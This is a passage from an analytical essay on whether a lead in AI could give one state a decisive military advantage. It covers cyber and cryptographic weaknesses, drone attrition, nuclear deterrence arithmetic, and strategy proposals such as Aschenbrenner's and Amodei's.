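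The best evidence that AI can find such weaknesses is very recent. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used a Claude model to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, though neither finding affected any system in use (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps messages secret and shows who sent them, so a state that could break it might be able to read a rival's communications or impersonate its officials.

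These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing them means moving to newer standards that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected the move to take several more years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. In the polarity model, DT is at least a few months even for the two companies that know most about the problem, and it would have been longer if the new standards had not already existed. A hostile state that secretly made the same discovery could have used it until its rivals replaced their systems.

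How much it could have done with the discovery is unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms or disclosed their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery is new and valid, and also saw no immediate threat. Two competing companies made their discoveries separately within months of each other, so a state that found such a weakness could not count on being the only one to know of it for long.

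Cyberattacks have done less in war than people feared. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that Russia had every reason to use all its cyberweapons against Ukraine and never came close to disabling Ukrainian society. But humans did most of the hacking in that war, so it is a weak guide to what the newest AI models could do. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of those companies sell cyber defences, so they know about the danger but also have an interest in warning of it.

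Cyber operations might make war less likely if both sides were good at them. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon points out that commanders who suspect intruders are hidden in their networks can't be confident that any complicated operation will work, and may decide not to start one. A one-sided advantage would make war more likely. Fearon thinks that if the leading state could clear intruders from its own networks and disable its enemy's, its conventional forces could become much more powerful, at least for a while.

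### Faster weapons research

Mitre uses the phrase "wonder weapon" for a decisive capability that emerges suddenly and benefits whoever gets it first. AI would contribute the design and much of the research, but someone would still have to obtain the materials, run the experiments, build factories and train soldiers to use the weapon. Fearon adds that turning a design into a working force takes thousands of small decisions, made by organisations whose members want different things and don't tell each other everything they know. A new weapon may also fail the first time it is used in combat.

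Suppose AI cuts the design of a new weapon to one month, but building it and training with it still take three years. The weapon is then ready after 37 months. A rival seven months behind in AI, the average gap between American and Chinese models, then needs two years to field a counter, so its counter is ready after 31 months, before the weapon arrives. If AI also cuts production and training to one year, the weapon is ready after 13 months, 18 months before the counter. Apart from the seven-month gap, these figures are invented, but they show why faster research alone might achieve little. Fearon suspects that the most important military effect of advanced AI may be to make one country's arms industry radically more efficient than everyone else's.

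Mitre told the senators that adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it in the history of military innovation. Rivals also adapt. Weisiger observes that both armies in Ukraine responded to the spread of drones with jamming equipment and simple netting. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's first target, so its owner has to keep replacing the ones it loses.

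A state that lags in AI has the best chance of countering a rival's new weapon if it notices the weapon early, copies what it can and fields cheap countermeasures to what it can't. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States also prepare this way, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons. These measures would not help much against a weapon that arrived without warning and worked the first time, but nobody has shown that AI can produce one.

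### Mass-produced autonomous forces

AI can replace the pilot or the crew. An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat or life support, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. Training one good AI pilot is enough for the whole fleet, because software can be copied. A state can therefore build many cheap aircraft instead of a few expensive ones.

Burdette and colleagues use an old model of attrition, the Lanchester square law, to compare the two approaches. The law measures a force's fighting strength as

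strength = quality × number²

In ScienceBlog's example, one side has 300 fighters, each nine times as lethal as one of the other side's 950 drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. The nine-to-one ratio comes from the Second World War, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. The RAND analysts doubt that any side could do much better against a capable opponent.

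The drones may also cost less in total. The report estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. With equal budgets, the side buying robotic fighters would have 4.7 times as many aircraft and could overcome an enemy quality advantage of up to 4.7², or about 22 to 1.

A leader with the best AI but too few factories could therefore lose to a laggard with adequate software and a larger industry. The leader could build cheap drones too, but if the laggard had twice as many, the leader's would have to be four times as good to match them. However, the square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy aircraft, which surprise, range and terrain often prevent. The leader could also try to destroy the laggard's drones on the ground or jam their communications before they fought.

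Defenders probably have the advantage on land. Fearon argues that an attacker has to cross open ground to take territory, so better surveillance and more accurate weapons expose the attacker more. Drones helped Ukraine hold off Russia, although they also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon sees more danger at the start of a war over Taiwan, when China might use AI-guided targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific. The United States could reduce that risk by dispersing its missiles and putting them on mobile launchers, if it had time.

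Time matters less with drones than in cyber operations, because building thousands of drones and the industry to replace them takes months or years, and so does building a defence. A force that large is also hard to hide, so a rival would probably have time to respond.

### Intelligence and deception

An army that knows where its enemy is can win with fewer weapons. AI can combine satellite images, intercepted signals and radar returns far faster than human analysts, and suggest targets. The army still needs sensors that cover the right places, communications that survive the fighting, and weapons within range.

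The enemy can use AI to hide. Burdette and colleagues imagine "fog of war machines", which would direct swarms of decoys, send fake radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. The hider has some mathematical advantage, because combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Many ordinary cases may still be easy, so the hider has to create hard ones, for example by using cheap decoys. A superintelligence also can't analyse information it does not have. In Fearon's example, a general chooses where to attack by tossing a coin in private, and even a superintelligence could not learn the result before the order went out.

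Better planning has limits too. Weisiger recalls that Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had recognised the deception sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AI might have recommended the same plan as the best available, but it would still have been risky.

The software for both finding and hiding could spread through an army in months, much faster than new aircraft could. The leading state might therefore have a real advantage for a short time, until its rival had enough decoys and had learned how to use them.

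Armed forces already use frontier models for work of this kind. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract. The following January, American forces used Claude during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to two people who spoke to Axios for *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). Axios could not confirm what Claude did, though the military had earlier used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. During the strikes on Iran a few weeks later, US Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Olson (2026), *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

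George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) reports that Claude helped the military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That figure doesn't show how many targets the United States would have struck without Claude. The claims about Claude's role rest largely on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not explained exactly how it used the model. Neither Venezuela nor Iran comes close to matching the United States militarily, so the campaigns there are also weak evidence about a war with China.

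They do show how hard it can be for a government to rely on AI that a private company controls. Fortune (2026) reports that after the Maduro raid, the Pentagon official Emil Michael worried that a software failure or a model's refusal might endanger soldiers in the next operation. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for anything lawful. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours before the strikes on Iran, but the military had built it so deeply into its systems that removing it would take months. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the removal was nearly complete by September.

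Everyday use of commercial AI models has spread quickly in the Pentagon. Its portal for them, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By late September, about half a million people were "power users" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). These figures measure adoption and don't show whether the software helps American forces fight better.

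### Political persuasion

A state might try to win without fighting, by persuading a rival's citizens or officials to give in. AI can hold separate conversations with millions of people and tailor its arguments to each person. The attacker also needs a way to reach them, which the rival's government can restrict by blocking AI services or warning the public.

People find AI persuasive when they talk to it openly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Covert influence is much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without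 telling them it was trying to change their minds. Across 3,160 people, eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

A hostile government would mostly have to use the covert method, since few people would agree to let an enemy's chatbot argue with them. A shift of one point could still decide a close election, and a campaign could run for years. But an opinion about economic policy is easier to change than a soldier's willingness to defend a country. Weisiger doubts that any message could make people act against their core interests, and expects citizens who suspected foreign AI propaganda to resist harder. Fearon is more worried about campaigns that spread distrust until a society can no longer act together. This seems easier because people don't have to agree with the attacker, but it would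 still leave the attacker far from defeating its rival.

### Technical superiority and lost wars

Even a state that won every battle might not get what it was fighting for. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Weisiger points out that it did not lack the military power to impose the kind of government it wanted, but failed for other reasons. Nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. Weisiger expects AI to bring real military advantages but doubts they would overcome this problem.

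One reply is that a large enough lead in AI would differ in kind from past military advantages. The United States left Afghanistan partly because it had tired of losing lives and spending money there. A state with millions of cheap robots might be able to occupy a country indefinitely without losing a soldier, and AI could watch the population more closely than any human police force. The leading state may also not need to govern anyone. It could gain a decisive advantage in Pimpale's sense by wrecking its rivals' laboratories and data centres, which is much simpler than building a friendly government.

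There is some historical evidence that gaps in military capability matter more as they grow. Weisiger concludes from the Iraq War that an army unprepared for modern battle should not fight a conventional war against an elite one. Weisiger expects AI to widen that gap further, but to bring smaller gains against another advanced military. By RAND's figures, better aircraft would have to be more than 22 times as lethal to beat cheap drones at equal cost, and the best historical example was nine times as lethal. Superintelligence might exceed nine times, but nobody has any evidence of how far.

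The reply also becomes hard to test if its supporters can credit AI with any power they like. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI could do anything that physics allows, no policy could protect anyone, and debating one would be pointless. The argument is more useful when it names a particular task, such as stopping a rival's AI research. A leader with much better cyberweapons and drones might manage that for a time, but it would have to keep attacking as the rival rebuilt, and the rival could answer with nuclear weapons.

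## Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

A rival that can still destroy the leader's cities is hard to dominate, even if the leader has better software, more drones and a much larger economy. Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House collection, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, uses North Korea as an example. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of the United States', and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Today it is fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has not been able to stop its weapons programme despite having thousands more warheads. If nuclear weapons protect North Korea this well, economic growth from AI would not by itself let the leader conquer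 China or Russia.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that deterrence was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think AI probably won't undermine deterrence, but that if it did, one state could gain an unmatched power to coerce its rivals (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 80,000 Hours interview, 2026). Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried that a large lead in AI could endanger deterrence.

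To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy its rival's weapons before the rival could fire them, cut them off from the people who can order their use, or shoot down nearly all of them in flight.

### The arsenals an attacker would face

The United States and Russia own about 83 percent of the warheads that the world's armed forces could use, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. The table gives the chapter's estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

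| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Submarines with ballistic missiles | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Missiles those submarines can carry | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Nuclear bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

Outsiders can't check these numbers closely. New START, the treaty that used to supply official American and Russian data, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In March the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than Kristensen and Korda's estimate. Forecasts have been less accurate. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's count for 2020 was still in the low 200s (Kristensen,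 Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). An attacker trying to destroy every weapon has to know how many there are. Intelligence agencies know more than they publish, and AI would help them, but a single uncounted missile could destroy one of the attacker's cities.

China's arsenal is more vulnerable to a surprise attack than its size suggests, because China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their missiles. An attacker could target the storage sites instead of hundreds of launchers. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that the government would give the armed forces warheads in normal times, given President Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, including leaders of the missile force. But China seems to be correcting this weakness. It may now supply warheads to a few mobile units during exercises and to its submarines on patrol. The Pentagon expects China to have more than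 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness.

The United States, at the other extreme, keeps about 970 warheads on submarines, and a fully loaded submarine usually carries 80 to 100. If an attack missed just one of these at sea, the United States would still have more warheads than North Korea.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If an attacker destroys each of n weapons with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that no weapon survives is

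p^n

Suppose a state has 300 nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one would leave three on average, and would have only a 5 percent chance of destroying them all (0.99^300). At 99.9 percent, the average number of survivors falls to 0.3 and the chance of destroying them all rises to 74 percent, which still leaves about a one in four chance of retaliation.

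An attacker facing the severe penalty in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example would need a more than 99 percent chance of success. If the defender had 300 weapons, the attacker's chance of missing any given one would have to be below about 1 in 30,000.

No attacker could be confident of such a figure. It takes about 3,000 successes in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a method fails less than once in a thousand attempts. A navy can practise on stand-ins for enemy submarines, but it can't rehearse against a rival's whole fleet while the rival tries to stop it. This is one of Fearon's main objections. A disarming strike would combine thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles and people, and even a superintelligence would have no real trials from which to estimate the odds.

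The formula also assumes that weapons survive or fail independently. Real weapons share bases, software, commanders and radio links, so one failure can disable many at once. If all 300 survived or failed together, the average number of survivors would still be three, but there would be a 99 percent chance that none survived, rather than 5 percent, and a 1 percent chance that all 300 did.

Cutting command links could have much the same effect. Suppose the attacker still destroys each weapon with 99 percent probability but also has a 50 percent chance of cutting every link, in which case any surviving weapons never receive an order. The chance of escaping retaliation is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.049), or about 52 percent, compared with 4.9 percent if the links hold.

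Shared failures can also ruin the attack. If every strike relies on one targeting system, and there is a 10 percent chance that the rival has secretly corrupted it, the attack has at most a 90 percent chance of complete success. A defender therefore gains more from several kinds of weapon with little in common than from many copies of one kind.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Seawater blocks most light and radio waves, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, in an ocean full of other noises. AI could pick out faint signals by combining data from many sensors, and some strategists fear that it will make the oceans "transparent". An attacker would still need sensors in the right waters. It would also need to destroy every submarine at about the same time, since the loss of one would alert the others.

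If the oceans did become transparent, small submarine fleets would be vulnerable. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of sinking each submarine would have a 53 percent chance of sinking all six of China's and a 28 percent chance of sinking all twelve that the United States usually keeps armed. The number of missiles on board doesn't affect these odds.

A threatened navy could keep its submarines in safer waters. Longer-range missiles let a submarine threaten distant targets while its own navy guards it. China has fitted its submarines with the JL-3 missile, which has a range of more than 10,000 kilometres. The older JL-2, with a range of about 7,200 kilometres, can't reach the continental United States from waters near China. Fearon also mentions that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not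 follow.

To destroy a mobile launcher on land, an attacker has to keep watching it until the weapon hits, or bombard the whole area the launcher could have reached. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could get to any point within 20 kilometres, if the roads allowed, which is an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. China has about 132 launchers for mobile intercontinental missiles, and can add decoys and move the real ones at random.

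The RAND analyst Edward Geist, whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining so much sensor data may be too hard for any computer. The same difficulty helps armies hide in conventional war, but it matters more for nuclear deterrence because a disarming strike needs an almost perfect picture of where the enemy's forces are, whereas an approximate one can be enough to win a battle.

A state can't hide its missile silos, but it can launch the missiles before an attack hits them. According to the Pentagon, China's early-warning satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. This could give a Chinese leader time to fire, but relying on such warnings increases the danger from false alarms. The attacker would therefore also have to blind the warning system, or fire from closer to shorten the flight.

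### Cutting off command and control

An attack on command and control looks attractive because one success could prevent the launch of hundreds of weapons. Governments already keep much of the equipment that controls nuclear weapons off outside networks, which is called air-gapping, and Fearon expects them to do so more thoroughly if AI makes hacking easier. Weisiger doubts that even AGI could reliably get past an air gap. Air gaps can be breached, as happened when Stuxnet, a computer worm, got into an isolated system at an Iranian uranium plant and damaged centrifuges. But an attacker would have to get into all of a nuclear power's separate systems, stay hidden in each, and make them all fail at the chosen time.

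Commanders reach submarines and mobile launchers by radio, so some links have to stay open. Fearon suggests protecting them with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 make the printed tables look especially sensible. If each code is random and used only once, an AI has no mathematical problem to solve, and an enemy would have to steal the table.

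A cyberattack would also disrupt command links only temporarily. Engineers would start repairing the links, and commanders would try other channels, so the attacker would have to find and destroy the weapons, or overthrow the government, before contact returned. A government can prepare by giving its crews several independent ways to receive an order. It can also allow crews or machines to launch without a new order if they lose contact with the capital, which makes retaliation more certain but creates its own dangers.

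If several parts of a nuclear force came to rely on the same AI model, an enemy who learned to mislead it could affect them all. Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, though they assume it does so mostly in supporting tasks such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring.

### Missile defence

Even a very good missile defence would be unlikely to stop every warhead in a large arsenal. Russia has about 1,600 warheads on ballistic missiles. A defence that stopped 99 percent of them would let about 16 through, and one that stopped 99.9 percent would let through one or two. The United States plans to build a national system called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

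The attacking side can make the defender's task harder for much less than the defender must spend to keep up. If it releases nine convincing decoys with each of 300 warheads, the defender faces 3,000 objects and needs 6,000 interceptors to fire two at each. Better AI might tell warheads from decoys, but only if the sensors record some difference between them. Fearon adds that hypersonic missiles and partially orbital weapons can change course unpredictably, and that crews can program missiles before launch so nobody can take control of them in flight.

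Nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worried about American missile defence. Fearon argues that a state facing a perfect missile defence would have a strong incentive to smuggle weapons in or hide them near their targets in advance. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields there, which shows how hard it is to close every route into a large country.

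A modest shield threatens a rival more when combined with a first strike. If an attacker destroys 99 percent of the rival's 300 weapons on the ground and then stops 90 percent of the survivors in flight, each weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. The chance that none gets through is 74 percent, the same as for a 99.9 percent effective strike with no shield. A defence that could never stop a full attack might therefore still threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, and AI could add to this threat by slightly improving both the strike and the shield.

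### What a partial success would be worth

Deterrence is a matter of degree. An attacker might reduce the retaliation it expects from 300 explosions on its soil to three, and decide that it could accept that. Weisiger argues, however, that rational leaders would almost never try a disarming strike when a single successful retaliation could do intolerable damage. Governments that rely on small arsenals seem to agree. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) observes that no nuclear power other than the United States and Russia sees a need for more than a few hundred weapons.

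Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. He compares an intense crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival will usually care more than one seeking dominance. But if AI reduced the damage the leading state expected from retaliation, that state could accept more risk and press harder in a crisis over Taiwan, for example, even if it could not disarm China.

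Fearon accepts that AI might make a first strike more likely to succeed if the other side did nothing. But the other side would probably respond, and Fearon doubts that many leaders would think a planned attack worth the risk. Even an expected loss of three cities might deter nearly everyone from conquest, though the leading state might become bolder in smaller disputes.

Deterrence also leaves much room for conflict below the nuclear level. SIPRI reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. A threat to destroy cities is less convincing as a response to economic growth, or to a cyberattack that slows a laboratory, than as a response to invasion. The leader might therefore outgrow a nuclear rival, or hold back the rival's research, without giving it a clear reason to retaliate.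 Countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally would lack even this protection against invasion.

### How large a lead it would take

Warnings that technology is eroding deterrence predate today's AI. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. Their later work cited more accurate weapons, which threaten hardened silos, and better sensors, which threaten forces that rely on hiding. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* recounts that they stood by their warning seventeen years after making it, and saw a growing danger that states would use nuclear escalation to coerce their enemies in conventional wars.

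No state has tried a disarming strike against a nuclear rival in the twenty years since the first warning, but that doesn't prove one would fail. Russia and China have had time to respond to the changes Lieber and Press described. Both have built new missiles and submarines, and China has about three times as many warheads as it had in 2020. If one state's lead in AI grew quickly, its rivals might not have that much time to respond.

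New nuclear forces take years to build. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches have failed. The American Sentinel missile is at least four years late. If the leader could field a new tracking system in two years and its rival needed three to build submarines that could evade it, the leader would have a year to act, even if both started on the same day.

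But the leader also needs hardware for its tracking system, and the rival can respond without building new submarines. It can send more of its existing submarines to sea, scatter its mobile launchers or load stored warheads onto missiles, probably within days or weeks. To prevent this, the leader would have to keep its breakthrough secret while building sensors across whole oceans. Pimpale's concern about a large gap is most convincing for methods that need little new hardware, such as a hidden flaw in command software, because the rival might not learn of the danger until the attack began. The IAPS analysis concludes that even if the leader tried more speculative ways to physically disable every launcher, it would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads could remain for retaliation.

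All of this reasoning relies on what people know about sensors, missiles and computers. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's claim that an ASI "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God", and suggest that people speculating about whether such a system could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Gorillas might foresee attacks like their own but not rifles, and people might likewise fail to foresee how an ASI could attack.

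The gorilla comparison is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't make a disarming strike likely. Unlike gorillas, humans have tested theories of physics, and some of the obstacles come from missing information, which intelligence alone can't supply. Fearon concedes having no answer if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five most serious problems. Fearon's case is strongest against AGI or an early superintelligence that still depends on human factories and existing sensors, and weaker against a system that has had years to do its own science and build its own industry, because nobody can say what weapons it would have.

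### When leaders believe the deterrent is failing

Leaders have to act before anyone can settle this argument. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, warns that a state might attack because it fears that a rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if that fear is technically unrealistic. Miles Brundage, a third contributor, also thinks that such a state could feel an overwhelming need to strike first.

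AI makes governments more likely to misjudge their strength relative to a rival's. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but have no reliable measure of a rival's AI, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is stronger. An intruder in a command network may also leave no visible sign, so a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its forces were already compromised.

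Fearon's point about testing applies to the rival as well as the leader. If the leader can't rehearse a disarming strike, its rival can't rehearse surviving one either, so neither has proof of whether the strike would work. That uncertainty should make the leader cautious, but it may also make the rival afraid.

A leader that wanted to calm its rival could try to show that it could not find the rival's submarines. To be convincing, it would have to reveal how well its sensors worked, which the rival could use to hide its submarines better. The rival could try to deter an attack by showing how its weapons would survive, but that would help the leader find them.

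## What a state could do with the advantage, and whether it would control the system

The threat to rivals depends on what the leader would do once nobody could stop it. The mildest course would be to let its economy outgrow everyone else's and leave other states alone. The leader would still decide who could buy its best technology and on what terms, and other governments would find it hard to refuse those terms. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS analysis of deterrence, would count China as "near-totally disempowered" if its ruling party lost power or if the country ceased to be a great power. The leader's economic dominance alone could cause that loss of status.

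The leader could go further and disable its rivals' AI projects by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing. It would have to repeat the attacks as rivals rebuilt in places that were harder to find. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably let developers build ASI on widely available hardware in the long run. A leader that wanted to remain the only state with ASI would then have to monitor more of the world's computers every year.

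An ultimatum might achieve as much with less force. The leader could demand that its rivals close their AI laboratories, admit inspectors or give up their nuclear weapons. To make its threat believable, it would have to show what it could do, but a cyberweapon loses much of its value once the target has seen it. The rivals would also expect further demands once they had disarmed. Libya agreed to abandon its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government.

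A state can overthrow a foreign government without invading. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagined giving dissidents everywhere an AI version of Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević. Dictators would be unable to block or censor it. Amodei presented this as help for people who want freedom, but a targeted government would probably see it as an attempt to overthrow it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he worries that a hostile state might use similar methods. It might take over other countries using only AI surveillance and propaganda, and its victims might never see a clear moment when a nuclear response seemed justified.

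Conquest would be the most violent option and perhaps the least useful. The leading state would need enough robots to take and hold territory, and it would gain workers its automated economy hardly needed. It might still attempt conquest out of ideology, or to make sure no rival ever recovered.

### Two plans for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed the best-known plan in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The United States and its democratic allies would build a lead of about two years. Once they were clearly going to win, they would offer China and other adversaries a deal. The democracies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in the adversaries' affairs. In return, the adversaries would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons. Aschenbrenner took the idea from the bargain over nuclear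 weapons, in which countries agreed not to build bombs in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology, and American military power backed the agreement.

Aschenbrenner doubted that a treaty signed earlier would hold. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, a state that secretly restarted its programme could overtake the others before they reacted.

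The lead would also give the United States time to check that its AI was under control. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion and still be 18 months ahead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so the same pause today would use up nearly all of the lead.

The plan is weakest in the period before the deal. Aschenbrenner expected states to be strongly tempted to attack a rival's AI clusters before the rival gained a permanent lead, yet he would have the democracies make their offer only once their victory was clear. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm the country and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. They also question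 whether the United States would use its lead to improve safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow its makers' intentions.

Amodei's 2024 plan, the "entente strategy", relies more on recruiting other countries. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, expand its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same resources. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to a growing number of countries if they supported its strategy. The remaining adversaries would become increasingly isolated until they preferred to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without a serious rival.

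The advantage democracies held in 1991 did not last, and Amodei acknowledges that liberal democracy has not won the final triumph some people then expected. The phrase "eternal 1991" also sounds very different in Beijing, where Communist leaders study the Soviet collapse as a disaster to avoid. *The Manhattan Trap* cites the phrase as a clear reason for China and Russia to worry about their security. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests.

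Amodei still favours a coalition. A summary published by Fudan University describes proposals for the United States and its allies to share supplies critical to AI and tighten controls on chip exports. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, reports that Amodei also wants governments to be able to block or reverse the release of models that independent assessors judge too dangerous, for example because humans might lose control of them. Anthropic holds that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". The company has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors, but its argument may still be right.

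### Winning, and winning at negligible cost

A government that could defeat its rivals might still decide that it wasn't worth doing. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which leaves the leader a negligible chance of failing to get what it wants, from an "overwhelming" one, which lets it succeed with negligible losses. The difference matters a great deal against a nuclear power, because an attacker almost certain to win the war could still lose a city to a single surviving missile.

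Delaney points out that a leader that went to war would lose trade and divert resources from explosive growth, even if its rival did not retaliate. If the leader's economy was doubling every year, a war that stopped growth for six months would leave it about 29 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. But a rival left alone might catch up, and Delaney notes that the United States might want to weaken China in advance to prevent that.

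Iraq shows how differently two American administrations can use the same kind of advantage. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military effect of a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. President George H. W. Bush stopped after liberating Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. After twelve years of sanctions, inspections and occasional air strikes, President George W. Bush invaded Iraq and overthrew Hussein, which the United States could have done in 1991. The country's leaders had changed, and the attacks of September 2001 had changed their view of which dangers were tolerable. Given this record, a Chinese government would have little reason to rely on the restraint of whoever was president.

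### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a decisive advantage is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some people urged the United States to exploit it. In 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the West should press the Soviet Union to join an international government, even at the risk of war. He expected Soviet leaders to give way, and thought war would come sooner or later if they refused. In *The Future of Mankind* (1950), he predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government with a monopoly on major weapons. It ended with several nuclear powers and no world government, which is a reason not to assume that rivalry between armed states must produce one winner.

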